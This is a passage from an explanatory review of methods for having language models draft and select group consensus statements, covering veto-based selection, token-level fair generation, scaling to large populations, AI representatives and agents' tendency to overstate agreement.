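Part of the gap between the two middle columns comes from generous constants in the proof, but part is unavoidable. Suppose the model only writes two texts, and half of the participants prefer each. With ε = 0.1, if one text makes up slightly more than 60 percent of the model's output, its supporters can block the other text, but the other side can't block theirs. Finding the acceptable text then requires learning which one the model writes more often, which takes about 65 draws for 95 percent confidence. With ε = 0.01, the split could be as close as 51 to 49, which takes about 6,800 draws. Making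 the tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many draws, whereas the number needed to include an acceptable text grows only tenfold. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth, and that the number of questions to participants must grow the same way.

### Who would read 10,800 drafts?

Each participant in the algorithm has to name the worst of up to 10,800 texts. They could do this by comparing two texts at a time and keeping the worse one, but the whole procedure would then take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict almost all of the answers, but the theorem assumes every answer is correct.

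A small change to the proof shows that the guarantee holds even when some predictions are wrong. Sampling uses at most half of the tolerance, which leaves the other half to cover wrong predictions. With ε = 0.1, up to 5 percent of the strikes can be wrong, or about 540 of 10,800. A strike counts as wrong only if it removes a text that the participant prefers to the final winner, so confusing someone's worst text with their third worst usually does no harm. If 10 percent of the strikes are wrong, the winner is still in the core with a tolerance of 0.15.

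This condition is easier to satisfy than the one in the error theorem for slates, but it has the same weakness. If the model consistently misjudges a small group, the theorem may hold even though the group's vetoes are applied to the wrong texts.

### Twenty drafts and twenty voters

Chooi and colleagues used far smaller samples in their experiments than the theorem requires. The voters were personas, short descriptions of invented people, including their age, job, religion and political views. For each of six topics, the researchers drew 100 adult personas and had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write one text from the perspective of each. The model then ranked all 100 texts as each persona would. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the texts and 20 of the voters, then calculated the critical epsilon of its choice using all 100 of each. They repeated this about 40 times per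 topic.

The veto rule used was a variant called veto by consumption, in which the order of the participants doesn't matter. Everyone "eats" their least favorite remaining text at the same speed, and the last one left wins. In the example with A, B, C and D, the two people in the majority finish D together and then eat C, while the third person eats A. A and C run out at the same moment, so B wins.

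| Rule | Average critical epsilon, abortion | Choices in the exact core, abortion | Average critical epsilon, other five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0–0.0014 |
| Borda (points for every rank) | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Random text | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0072–0.0108 |
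| Plurality (first places only) | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0128–0.0460 |

The veto rule almost always picked a text that no coalition could block, even though it was given only a fifth of the texts and a fifth of the voters. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic, probably because the text with the most first-place votes is often one side's favorite.

Schulze usually did well. On five of the six topics, its average critical epsilon was no more than 0.004, and even on abortion three quarters of its choices were in the exact core. But in its worst run on abortion, the critical epsilon was above 0.14. The main reason to want a guarantee is to prevent such rare but serious failures, which are hard to see in an average.

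The table also suggests why twenty texts were enough. On abortion, 58 percent of all the texts were in the exact core, and on the other topics more than 70 percent were, so a rule that picks from twenty texts has many good options. The proof, however, also has to cover populations in which only a tiny share of the texts is acceptable.

Each persona was prompted to write a "bridging statement" that aimed to find common ground, which made the task easier still because the voting rules were applied only to attempted compromises. If the personas had bluntly stated their own side's view, fewer texts would probably have been acceptable, and the differences between the rules might have been larger.

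Simulated voters can also introduce ranking errors. When Chooi and colleagues had the model score all 100 texts at once at low reasoning effort, its rankings almost exactly reversed the order in which it had seen the texts (a correlation of −0.987). They avoided this by having it repeatedly pick the ten best and ten worst of the remaining texts. Anyone who uses a model to predict rankings of a long list should check for the same error, because under a veto rule, texts could receive vetoes just for appearing first or last.

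Chooi and colleagues also applied the rules to existing rankings by real people, including those from the Habermas Machine trials, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. Among the standard rules, Borda again had the lowest critical epsilon and plurality the highest.

### Letting the model write the compromise

A model can read the twenty texts and write a new one instead of selecting from them. Chooi and colleagues tried this with four different inputs: the topic alone, the twenty texts, the texts with the voters' rankings, and the topic with descriptions of the voters.

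On abortion, the new texts had average critical epsilons between 0.0030 and 0.0103. These ranged from slightly to clearly better than Schulze but were worse than the veto rule. Chooi and colleagues conclude that generation does better than many standard rules, including Schulze. Their figures support this for abortion, but Schulze usually did better on the other topics. The version that used the rankings beat Schulze on only two of the six topics. On how to increase trust in elections, all four versions did worse than a random text.

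Generation did much worse when all the voters were conservative. These are the results for abortion:

| Method | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| New text from the topic alone | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| New text from twenty texts | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| New text from twenty texts and rankings | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| New text from descriptions of the voters | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |

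A critical epsilon of 0.28 is a serious failure. A text would get this score if, for example, 60 percent of voters all preferred the same 68 percent of the other texts to it.

The problem may come partly from the instruction to write "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives", which a model could interpret as the middle of the whole population even when it is writing for a group of conservatives. But the same instruction caused much less trouble with progressive voters, so what the model treats as a reasonable middle on abortion also seems to be closer to the progressive personas. The problem was much smaller on some other topics, such as healthcare, where the text written from the topic alone scored only 0.0050 with conservative voters.

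The veto rule avoided this failure because it chose from texts that came from the group. A compromise written by a model could still be useful if it were added to the list and participants could strike it out like any other draft.

### A text that nobody likes

A veto rule selects texts that people can't easily block, whether or not they like them. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with three people and four options. One person approves b and c, another approves b and d, and the third approves c and d. Each person puts option a in third place and the remaining option last. With these numbers, each person can block their last choice, so together they block b, c and d. That leaves only a, which nobody approves, even though two of the three people approve each of the other options.

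Something similar happens with real preferences. Dong and colleagues tested a version of the core in which people can only help to block options they disapprove of. In all nine political election surveys they examined, this version admitted at least one candidate whom fewer than half of the voters approved of. In the typical survey, only 4 percent of voters approved of the least popular admitted candidate.

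One proposal is to measure a coalition's size against the number of people who approve the option, instead of against everyone. If 60 of 100 people approve a text, 20 who disapprove of it count as a third rather than a fifth. This rules out every text that fewer than half of the participants approve, while keeping a small group's power close to proportional. In the example with three people, it would reject all four options. Rejecting them all may be right for a group looking for common ground, but a group that needs a statement would have to write more drafts or accept a lower standard.

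Protecting minorities can also lower the group's total satisfaction. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) models participants and options as points in a space, with people preferring closer options. It divides the total distance from the participants to the winner by the smallest such total for any option. The best rules that use only rankings keep this ratio at 3 or below. When the winner comes from the veto core, the ratio can reach 2m − 1 for m options, which is 31 for sixteen drafts.

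Their rule allows compromises between these extremes. Each person approves their k favorite drafts and then casts k vetoes, each of which cancels one approval. With sixteen drafts and k = 4, the ratio is at most 9, but a group must include more than a quarter of the participants to be sure of blocking a draft that all its members rank last. In the full core, more than a sixteenth is enough. These ratios are worst cases, and the good results for Borda suggest that the two goals conflict much less in practice. Chooi and colleagues propose choosing the draft with the highest Borda score among those in the core, which would help when many drafts qualify.

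### Who chooses the distribution?

The guarantee covers every text the model could write, but weights each text by how often the model writes it. In a town of 100 people, 60 want to close a street to cars, 40 want to keep it open, and both camps would accept closing it at weekends as their second choice. Suppose 50 percent of the model's drafts propose closing the street at weekends, 25 percent propose closing it fully and 25 percent propose keeping it open. The 40 people who want the street open prefer 75 percent of the drafts to full closure, and they need only 60 percent to block it. Nobody can block the weekend closure, and it is the only text in the core.

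Now suppose the drafts mostly repeat what the residents want, so that 55 percent propose closing the street, 5 percent propose weekends and 40 percent propose keeping it open. The motorists prefer only 45 percent of the drafts to full closure, so they can no longer block it. The other camp can block the weekend compromise, because it prefers 55 percent of the drafts to that option and needs only 40 percent. Full closure wins, as it would under majority rule, although nobody's preferences have changed.

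The usefulness of a veto therefore depends on the texts the model tends to write. If half of the drafts are so bad that everybody ranks them last, a group with half of the participants or fewer cannot block any of the other drafts. Giving equal weight to every possible sequence of words would fail for the same reason, because nearly all sequences are gibberish and almost any sensible text would pass.

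Chooi and colleagues see this dependence as partly an advantage. In their example with 99 neutral statements and one insult, the minority can block the insult if it has more than 1 percent of the participants. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs more than 11 percent. The protection weakens as the model becomes more biased against the minority. If the model wrote insults 30 percent of the time, the minority would need more than 30 percent of the participants even with no tolerance.

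They suggest several ways to choose the distribution. One is to use a base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, because such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to train a model to be neutral. A third is to pick a random participant each time and write a text from that person's perspective, as in the experiments. This ties the distribution to the group, but the street example shows that it can bring back majority rule if the texts only repeat each camp's demands. It works better if the texts are serious attempts at compromise, but the results then depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

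### The case for ignoring duplicates

The Schulze method doesn't have this weakness, at least for exact duplicates. Tessler and colleagues used it to stop similar statements from splitting the vote, and it also prevents anyone from gaining influence by adding copies. This matters more in a system like *Habermolt*, where every participant's AI agent can add statements to the list.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), three of the researchers who developed the veto algorithm, argue in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that methods for training language models on human preferences should work well even when some alternatives are overrepresented in the data. This imbalance can come from accidental repetition or deliberate manipulation. The same concern applies to a veto rule whose distribution comes from a model that strongly favors certain kinds of statements.

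In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) proves that with four or more options, near-duplicates can change the winner under Schulze even if only a tiny share of voters treat them differently. In one election constructed for the proof, a text wins while its near-duplicate is on the list, but removing either of the two makes a completely different text win. Delemazure also studied sets of real rankings, including 2,581 from the Habermas Machine's data, each with five participants and four statements. The more alike two options were, the less likely removing one was to change the result, especially under rules such as Schulze. Schulze's protection against near-duplicates is therefore imperfect but still useful in practice.

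Schulze gives a united majority the final say, whatever the model writes. The veto rule reduces the majority's power, but gives some of it to whoever supplies the drafts. For a text meant to express common ground, the veto rule seems the better choice if the organizers can show that their drafts don't favor one side. They could test this by collecting drafts from several models and calculating the winner's critical epsilon separately for each model's drafts. If it is close to zero every time, the result doesn't depend on the tendencies of one model.

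## Can fairness be built into the choice of each word?

The Habermas Machine, generative social choice and the veto rule all test for fairness only after a model has finished its drafts. Carter Blair and Kate Larson object to this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (October 2025). When a prompt asks a model for a text that is fair to everyone, nobody can see how the model interprets "fair", which trade-offs it makes or whose points it emphasises. They argue that this gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda.

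Their alternative applies a fairness criterion while the text is being written, one token at a time. They propose two methods. The first produces a lottery over statements and has a proof of fairness, but it requires a list of every possible text. The second searches for a single statement and works for texts of realistic length, but it has no such proof.

### A tree of partial texts

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability, picking one, and repeating this with the longer text. All the texts it could write form a tree that starts from an empty text, where each branch adds a token and each leaf is a complete statement. Blair and Larson treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action gives every participant a reward.

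The rewards come from a separate model for each participant. This can be an ordinary language model that is given the participant's opinion and prompted to write a statement reflecting only that opinion, or a model fine-tuned for that person. A token counts as good for the participant if their model gives it a high probability. The participant's utility is the probability that their model would write the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens.

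In an example from the 2026 conference version, one participant wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. Both of their models give "invest in clean energy" a value of 0.7 as the continuation of "We should". The next phrase, "with a diverse portfolio", gets 0.8 from the first and 0.9 from the second, so the complete text has utilities of 0.56 and 0.63. "Go nuclear" has utilities of only 0.20 and 0.60. (The values are illustrative and don't all add up to 1, as real probabilities would.)

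Another model, which sees everyone's opinions, proposes the candidate tokens at each step. This keeps the tree manageable, but a model still determines which texts are possible. In one experiment it proposed only two tokens per step, so the text could never continue with the model's third choice.

### A lottery in the ex-ante core

Suppose five residents are deciding about a street, and their models give three possible texts these probabilities:

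| Text | Three residents who want it closed | Two residents who want it open |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street every day | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Close the street at weekends | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keep the street open | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A lottery assigns each text a chance of being the outcome. A participant's expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by these chances. Blair and Larson choose the lottery *p* that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of all the participants' expected utilities:

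NW(p) = U₁(p) × U₂(p) × … × Uₙ(p)

Here the best lottery gives daily closure a 64 percent chance and an open street 36 percent. The expected utilities are 0.42 for each of the three and 0.28 for each of the two, which multiply to about 0.0058. Choosing weekend closure for certain would give a product of only 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024.

This lottery is in the ex-ante core. "Ex ante" means that the test applies before the draw. A coalition S can object to a lottery p if there is another lottery q for which

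(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. *Fair mixing* (2017) describes the underlying idea as giving each person an equal share of the decision power, which coalitions can pool. The two residents who want the street open control 40 percent of the probability. Spending it all on their favorite text would give them 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, less than the 0.28 they already have. The other three could get 0.36, less than their 0.42. If the outcome were certain daily closure, the two could object, because they would have only 0.1.

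*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) gives a short proof that maximizing the product always leads to the core. Suppose the lottery p maximizes the product. Moving a little probability from p to any other lottery q can't increase the product, so the ratios Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p), added up over all n participants, come to at most n. If a coalition S could object to p in favor of some q, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, contradicting the bound.

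Choosing the lottery also doesn't require putting different participants' utilities on a common scale. If one participant's model gives every text a tenth of the probability that other models give it, every lottery's product shrinks by the same factor, so the best lottery stays the same. There may be several best lotteries, but Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, prove that each participant's expected utility is the same in all of them.

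### From the lottery to the next word

Once the lottery is known, it can be converted into a rule for choosing each token. The probability of choosing a token is the total lottery probability of the complete texts that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total for all complete texts that begin with the text so far. Suppose a lottery gives 30 percent to daily closure, 20 percent to weekend closure and 50 percent to an open street, and only the two closure texts begin with "Close". The writer begins with "Close" half of the time, and then continues to daily closure in 60 percent of those cases.

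Blair and Larson prove that writing this way reproduces the lottery over complete texts exactly, so the word-by-word rule adds nothing to the fairness of the result. The formula needs that lottery before it can produce even the first word, and an organiser who has the lottery could just as well draw a complete text from it.

### Every leaf of the tree

The method therefore needs every participant's utility for every leaf. Blair and Larson tested it on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 leaves. They used random vectors for the tokens and participants, not real text. For each lottery, they computed how much a coalition could improve its members' utilities with its share of the probability. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarized the participants were. Coalitions could improve on both a uniform lottery and the single text with the highest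 total utility, and the improvement grew with polarization. The theorem already implied the result for the Nash lottery, so that part of the test mainly checks that the calculation works.

With 20 choices per step and 50 tokens, the tree would have 20⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) leaves. Even two choices per step would give about 10¹⁵. The running time is polynomial in the number of leaves, but this helps little because that number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

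Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. With blocks of ten, a 50-token text takes five steps, and 20 options per step give 3.2 million texts. A computer could handle that many, but the core guarantee then covers only those texts, which again form a fixed list, though a very long one written by a model. They compare this to judging an election by the candidates who actually ran. They also prove that the loss from this restriction has no limit, because the blocks could leave out the one text that everybody likes.

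### A fair lottery can draw an unpopular text

In the street example, the fair lottery never selects the compromise, weekend closure. Whichever text it draws, at least two of the five residents get the one to which their model assigns the lowest probability. Choosing weekend closure with certainty would be outside the core, because the three residents who want closure would get 0.3 from it but could get 0.36 by using their share of the probability. If the three drafts were equally common, weekend closure would be the only text that nobody could block under the veto-based test for single statements.

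*Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) describes the same problem with private goods. If two people want one item, drawing lots is fair, even though one of them gets nothing. If there are two items and the winner takes both, each person still has an equal chance beforehand, but the result is unfair because each could have had one. Research on committee elections already combines guarantees before and after the draw, according to *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026). It seems organisers could do something similar for statements by first removing every text that fails a minimum standard, such as the veto test, and then computing the lottery over the rest. That lottery would be in the core relative to the remaining texts.

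The outcome is also sensitive to the utilities. If the probabilities in each column were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the compromise at 0.4, the lottery would choose weekend closure every time. Someone could object to that too, because nobody's favorite text would have any chance. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) measures a person's influence by the probability of their favorite option, and shows that a lottery with maximum Nash welfare can fail a core defined by that measure.

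This sensitivity is much worse for real texts, because a text's utility is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose a participant's model gives the tokens of text A an average probability of 0.5 and those of an equally long text B 0.4. Over 50 tokens, A's utility is about 70,000 times B's. By this measure, the participant would prefer a one-in-1,000 chance of A, with a worthless text otherwise, to a guarantee of B. With such extreme utilities, compromises rarely win. If everyone has a different favorite, the lottery comes close to picking a participant at random and using their favorite text.

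The proof works for any non-negative utilities, so this isn't a flaw in it. Organisers could replace the probabilities with predicted ratings on a seven-point scale and keep the guarantee.

### Searching for one statement

A group that needs one statement can't rely on the core. Fain and colleagues show why with an example of two people and two outcomes, each useful to only one person. Either choice leaves one person with nothing, although a half chance of the outcome they prefer would have been worth something to them. Blair and Larson therefore use egalitarian welfare instead, looking for the text that is best for the least satisfied participant. They work with the log probabilities of the tokens, which can be summed over the text.

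They try two kinds of search. Beam search keeps a few promising partial texts, say four. At each step, it extends each of them with every candidate token, scores each result by its utility to the participant who values it least, and keeps the best four. With 20 candidates per step and a text of 50 tokens, it scores about 4,000 extensions, while an exhaustive search would score about 10⁶⁵ complete texts.

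Finite lookahead keeps only one partial text but looks several tokens ahead before adding each one. This should reduce hedging. A search that considers only the next token may choose a noncommittal word because every more definite word would displease somebody. Looking further ahead can show that a controversial opening leads to a qualification that everybody accepts.

Both searches can miss the best text, because they may drop a partial text that scores badly but might have had an excellent ending. Blair and Larson say they have no theoretical guarantee for the single-statement case. Both searches end by asking a language model to repair the last few sentences if they are repetitive or incomplete, so the final text may differ slightly from the one the search scored.

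### The experiments

The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, each with four or five opinions. The measure was egalitarian perplexity, which is the highest perplexity of a text for any participant, so lower is better. A participant's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that their model assigns to the text's tokens. For example, if that mean is one in four, the perplexity is 4.

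Beam search averaged 2.87 and lookahead 4.18. The best of four ordinary drafts scored 6.35, a version of the Habermas Machine built from prompts scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69. However, both searches looked for text to which Llama assigned high probability, and Llama also produced the scores. The original machine's statements came from a different model and a process that was not designed to lower perplexity.

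A second experiment was more informative because it used other models as judges. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements for five scenarios, and both Gemma and Llama measured their perplexity. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, ranked the six methods' statements from each participant's point of view. The last column shows each method's worst rank across participants, averaged over the runs.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
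|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search ranked second on the Gemma-based measure but fifth on the Llama-based one, so much of its advantage disappeared when a different model did the scoring. Simply drawing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the lowest egalitarian perplexity did best on all three measures. The Habermas Machine had a far higher perplexity than the best of five drafts, yet GPT-4.1 ranked the two almost equally, so most of that perplexity gap seems to have little to do with how well a statement represents people.

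More drafts helped when perplexity decided which to keep. Gemma's score, where lower is better, fell from 18.59 with one draft to 6.92 with twenty, with no further gain at fifty. The Habermas Machine's results stayed flat with more drafts, but it chooses by predicted rankings, so there was no reason to expect its perplexity to improve. A wider beam didn't reliably help. Keeping eight partial texts gave worse results than keeping four on every measure. Blair and Larson suggest this is probably because the search discards texts too early based on partial scores.

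### Does a likely text have people's support?

All of this depends on whether a high probability means that a participant would endorse the text, and one of the published statements gives good reason to doubt that. Two of the five participants answered yes when asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, but beam search produced a statement that begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Beam search's average egalitarian perplexity on this question was 3.22, the best of any method. Choosing the best of four drafts averaged 8.57, but its published statement acknowledged both the progress and the problems, and the two participants who said yes would surely have preferred it.

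A text can be likely for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion, such as its length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token text is about a million times as likely as a 40-token text, even if both fit the participant equally well. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over tokens, but padding can then improve a text's score, since repetition is easy to predict. In a lookahead statement on Britain's ties to Europe, the last three sentences all start with "Let's".

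Common phrases are also more likely than specific proposals. In a test using the opinions of 41 people from Bowling Green, beam search produced a statement about housing, public transport and inclusiveness that scored 3.29. The prompted Habermas Machine produced one that also mentioned traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights, and it scored 14.08. Some residents may have wanted those details.

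Comparing each participant's model with a neutral one would remove some of these effects, because both models would give a stock phrase a high probability. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the source of the idea that a model's probabilities contain rewards, includes this comparison in its formula. Blair and Larson leave it out of the utilities, though they use it in a separate test of whether prompted models respond to the right words. In that test, telling the model that it was morning had its largest effect where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti", and telling it that someone favored stricter gun laws had its largest effect where "more" replaced "less". The result is encouraging, but the test covers only a few handmade sentences.

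Even with the comparison, probabilities can depend too much on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Rewards based on probabilities ranked the original answers perfectly but got only about 2 percent of paraphrased pairs right, far worse than guessing. Reward models with a separate output for the score, like the Habermas Machine's, got all the paraphrased pairs right. The gap was smaller on more realistic data, and these models learned from examples, whereas Blair and Larson only prompted theirs. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found a similar weakness in widely used models. Even after training on human preferences, most of the models it tested gave the preferred text a higher probability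 in less than 60 percent of cases.

The only direct evidence from people is the weak correlation with 42 participants' ratings of statements on abortion. That test used the average over tokens, but the lottery uses the full product. The test also asked the model to paraphrase an opinion, while the search prompts asked it to write a statement. Blair and Larson recommend using the outputs as material for discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better. Researchers could test whether lower perplexity increases support by asking a few groups to rate both the beam search statement and the best of 50 drafts.

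## Do the methods hold up with very large groups and with people who try to manipulate them?

The Habermas Machine's trials used groups of about five people, and the abortion slate drew on the answers of 100. A city would have thousands of times as many participants, and some would have reasons to cheat. Computing power probably won't stop these methods from handling larger groups. People's time is a tighter limit, and the AI representatives meant to save that time make errors that their users rarely correct. Manipulation is most dangerous when a single model reads everyone's opinions at once.

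### The number of predictions

In each round of Process 1, a model predicts how everyone who is still without a statement would rate the new one. With n participants and k statements, the number of predictions is

n + n(k − 1)/k + … + n/k = n(k + 1)/2

For a million people and five statements, this comes to 3 million. Process 2, which writes each statement for a random sample, needs about 3.2 million because it removes slightly fewer people in each round.

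These totals assume one draft per round. Fish and colleagues tried several, which took up to about 2,300 predictions for 100 people, so the same design would need about 23 million for a million people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that most general-purpose models took more than eight seconds to judge a summary from one person's point of view, while a small model trained for the task took 0.03 seconds. Running 23 million predictions one after another would take almost six years at eight seconds each, or eight days at 0.03 seconds each. But predictions for different people don't depend on one another, so an organiser could run a thousand at a time and finish in about two days even with the slow models.

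Scaling to large groups is no harder for methods that choose a single statement. For a simulated election with a million voters and sixteen drafts, the Habermas Machine would need 16 million predictions, one for each voter and draft. The veto procedure of Chooi and colleagues can use a sample of participants whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

### Drafting for a thousand people

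A model can make a prediction from one person's text, but it has to consider many people's texts to write a draft. Tessler and colleagues report that the amount of text the largest models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, and they think it may eventually stop being a limit. However, a model that can fit a thousand opinions into its context window may still not use them well.

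*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had 18 models summarize between 10 and 300 opinions on each of ten questions. The small trained model's scores for the summaries rose as the number of opinions increased to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models fail to use larger sets. This may be too harsh, because a hundred random opinions probably contain most of the common views, and a summary has limited room for more. The levelling off would still be bad for people with rare views, which may appear only in the larger sets.

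Statements based on so many opinions are also hard to check, because a reader might have to go through all 1,000 to find out whether the model had invented a view. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for everybody. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

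This design could weaken the link between the final statement and what most people think. If a majority decides at each level, six people can decide for their table, six tables for their cluster, and six clusters for the whole group, so 216 well-placed residents out of 1,000 could determine the result. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but an organised group that could choose its tables might arrange it.

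### AI representatives

Participants in the abortion survey spent a median of 26 minutes writing. If a million people each spent that long, the total would be more than 430,000 hours, or around 250 years of full-time work. Half an hour each may be reasonable for one important question, but hardly anyone could spend that long on every question a city council decides. An AI representative is a language model that takes part on one person's behalf, so that the person doesn't have to take part in every decision.

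Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues applied this idea to consensus statements in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), work they first presented in 2023. They used 1,662 discussions in which 2,290 people had written opinions and then critiques for the Habermas Machine. They trained two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques in the participants' place, but the opinions still came from the participants.

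By their definition, a good representative leads to a final statement that is worth as much to the participants as the one the person would have led to, even if it doesn't use the person's own words. Statements revised in response to the trained models' critiques had about the same predicted approval as those revised in response to people's real critiques, even when the models replaced everyone in the group.

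But the test was lenient. The approval figures came from another model rather than from participants. The researchers also observed that the Habermas Machine tends to disregard unusual critiques, so a bad substitute for one person's critique may not affect the outcome. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger model included this worry in its critique, while the smaller model wrote only that the statement captured the nuances of the issue well. Jarrett and colleagues intended such models for simulations and did not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

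The platform in *Habermolt* lets agents take part in deliberations on behalf of real users. By May 2026, it had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Once an agent has notes on its user's views, it can join new deliberations by itself at regular intervals. The platform recalculates the winning statement whenever anything changes, and places each new statement in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until the agent updates it.

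The researchers compared the platform's winning statements in ten deliberations with those from nine other methods, using two models as judges. The first judge found the platform's statement more representative than one from an ordinary prompt in 62 percent of comparisons, and the second did so in 93 percent. A prompt that asked for specific proposals produced the most practical statements, which the two judges scored 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the platform's. The researchers conclude that designers have to trade representativeness against practicality, but the judges disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were. The first judge preferred them to the ordinary prompt's statements in 26 percent of comparisons. The second did so in 87 percent, so by its scores the specific statements were only slightly less representative than the platform's.

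Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that seems likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were suspiciously alike, so many users probably didn't check them. Correcting the notes changes only future opinions. An error stays in every deliberation the agent has already joined, so users with more active agents have more to correct.

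People seem willing to use representatives but would rather take part themselves. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested three ways for 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget. Participants discussed it themselves with four AI agents, sent an agent to the discussion after an interview, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget. Most preferred to discuss it themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants also changed their views more when they took part directly, so people who send an agent may miss some of what deliberation is for.

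### Do agents agree as often as people?

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to replay 100 human group discussions of the Wason task. In this logic puzzle, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side must have an even number on the other." The correct answer for this rule is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers. Each agent started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion.

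The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people did. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1 percent ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the agent groups in the model's chat mode and 95.6 percent in its reasoning mode. A second comparison, which used the answers that people in 98 groups had submitted, gave nearly the same gaps, of 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the data. The comparison planned in advance gave even larger gaps, but it made full agreement among humans look rarer than it was, because about a fifth of the people had never written anything.

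The agents could also agree and be wrong. When Shao disguised the puzzle by replacing its letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7 percent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74 percent of all these groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A model that can solve a logic puzzle has good reason to abandon a wrong answer. Only 17 percent of the reasoning-mode agents kept their assigned answer throughout, and on the original puzzle, 91 percent of their groups agreed even when the agents couldn't see one another's messages. A political question, such as whether to close a street, has no such solution that would lead everyone to agree. The chat mode is more worrying for opinions, because agreement rose from 31 to 87 percent when agents could read one another's messages. If this was partly because agents gave in to the majority, the same could happen in a political discussion.

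The little evidence on opinions is mixed. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in all, and the agents held on to their assigned opinions more firmly than the people had. But when Anthis and colleagues had agents write policy statements on behalf of simulated people, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. We can't yet say whether agents agree too much or too little about political questions, so organisers shouldn't use agreement among agents to estimate agreement among people.

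Public data from the Habermas Machine's UK trials would allow a better test. Researchers could give each agent one participant's opinion, have it rank the statements that person saw, and compare the winning statements with those chosen in the real votes.

### Misreporting one's views

If drafts are chosen by their average predicted rating, a participant can try to gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose the predicted ratings of three people are 6, 5 and 3 for one draft and 4, 4 and 5 for another. The first draft has the higher average, 4.67 to 4.33. If the third person writes a much angrier opinion and their predicted rating for the first draft drops from 3 to 1, its average falls to 4 and the second draft wins. Tessler and colleagues mention this risk as a drawback of adding up ratings. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, the angrier opinion wouldn't help, because the third person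 already ranks the second draft higher and that draft still loses by two votes to one.

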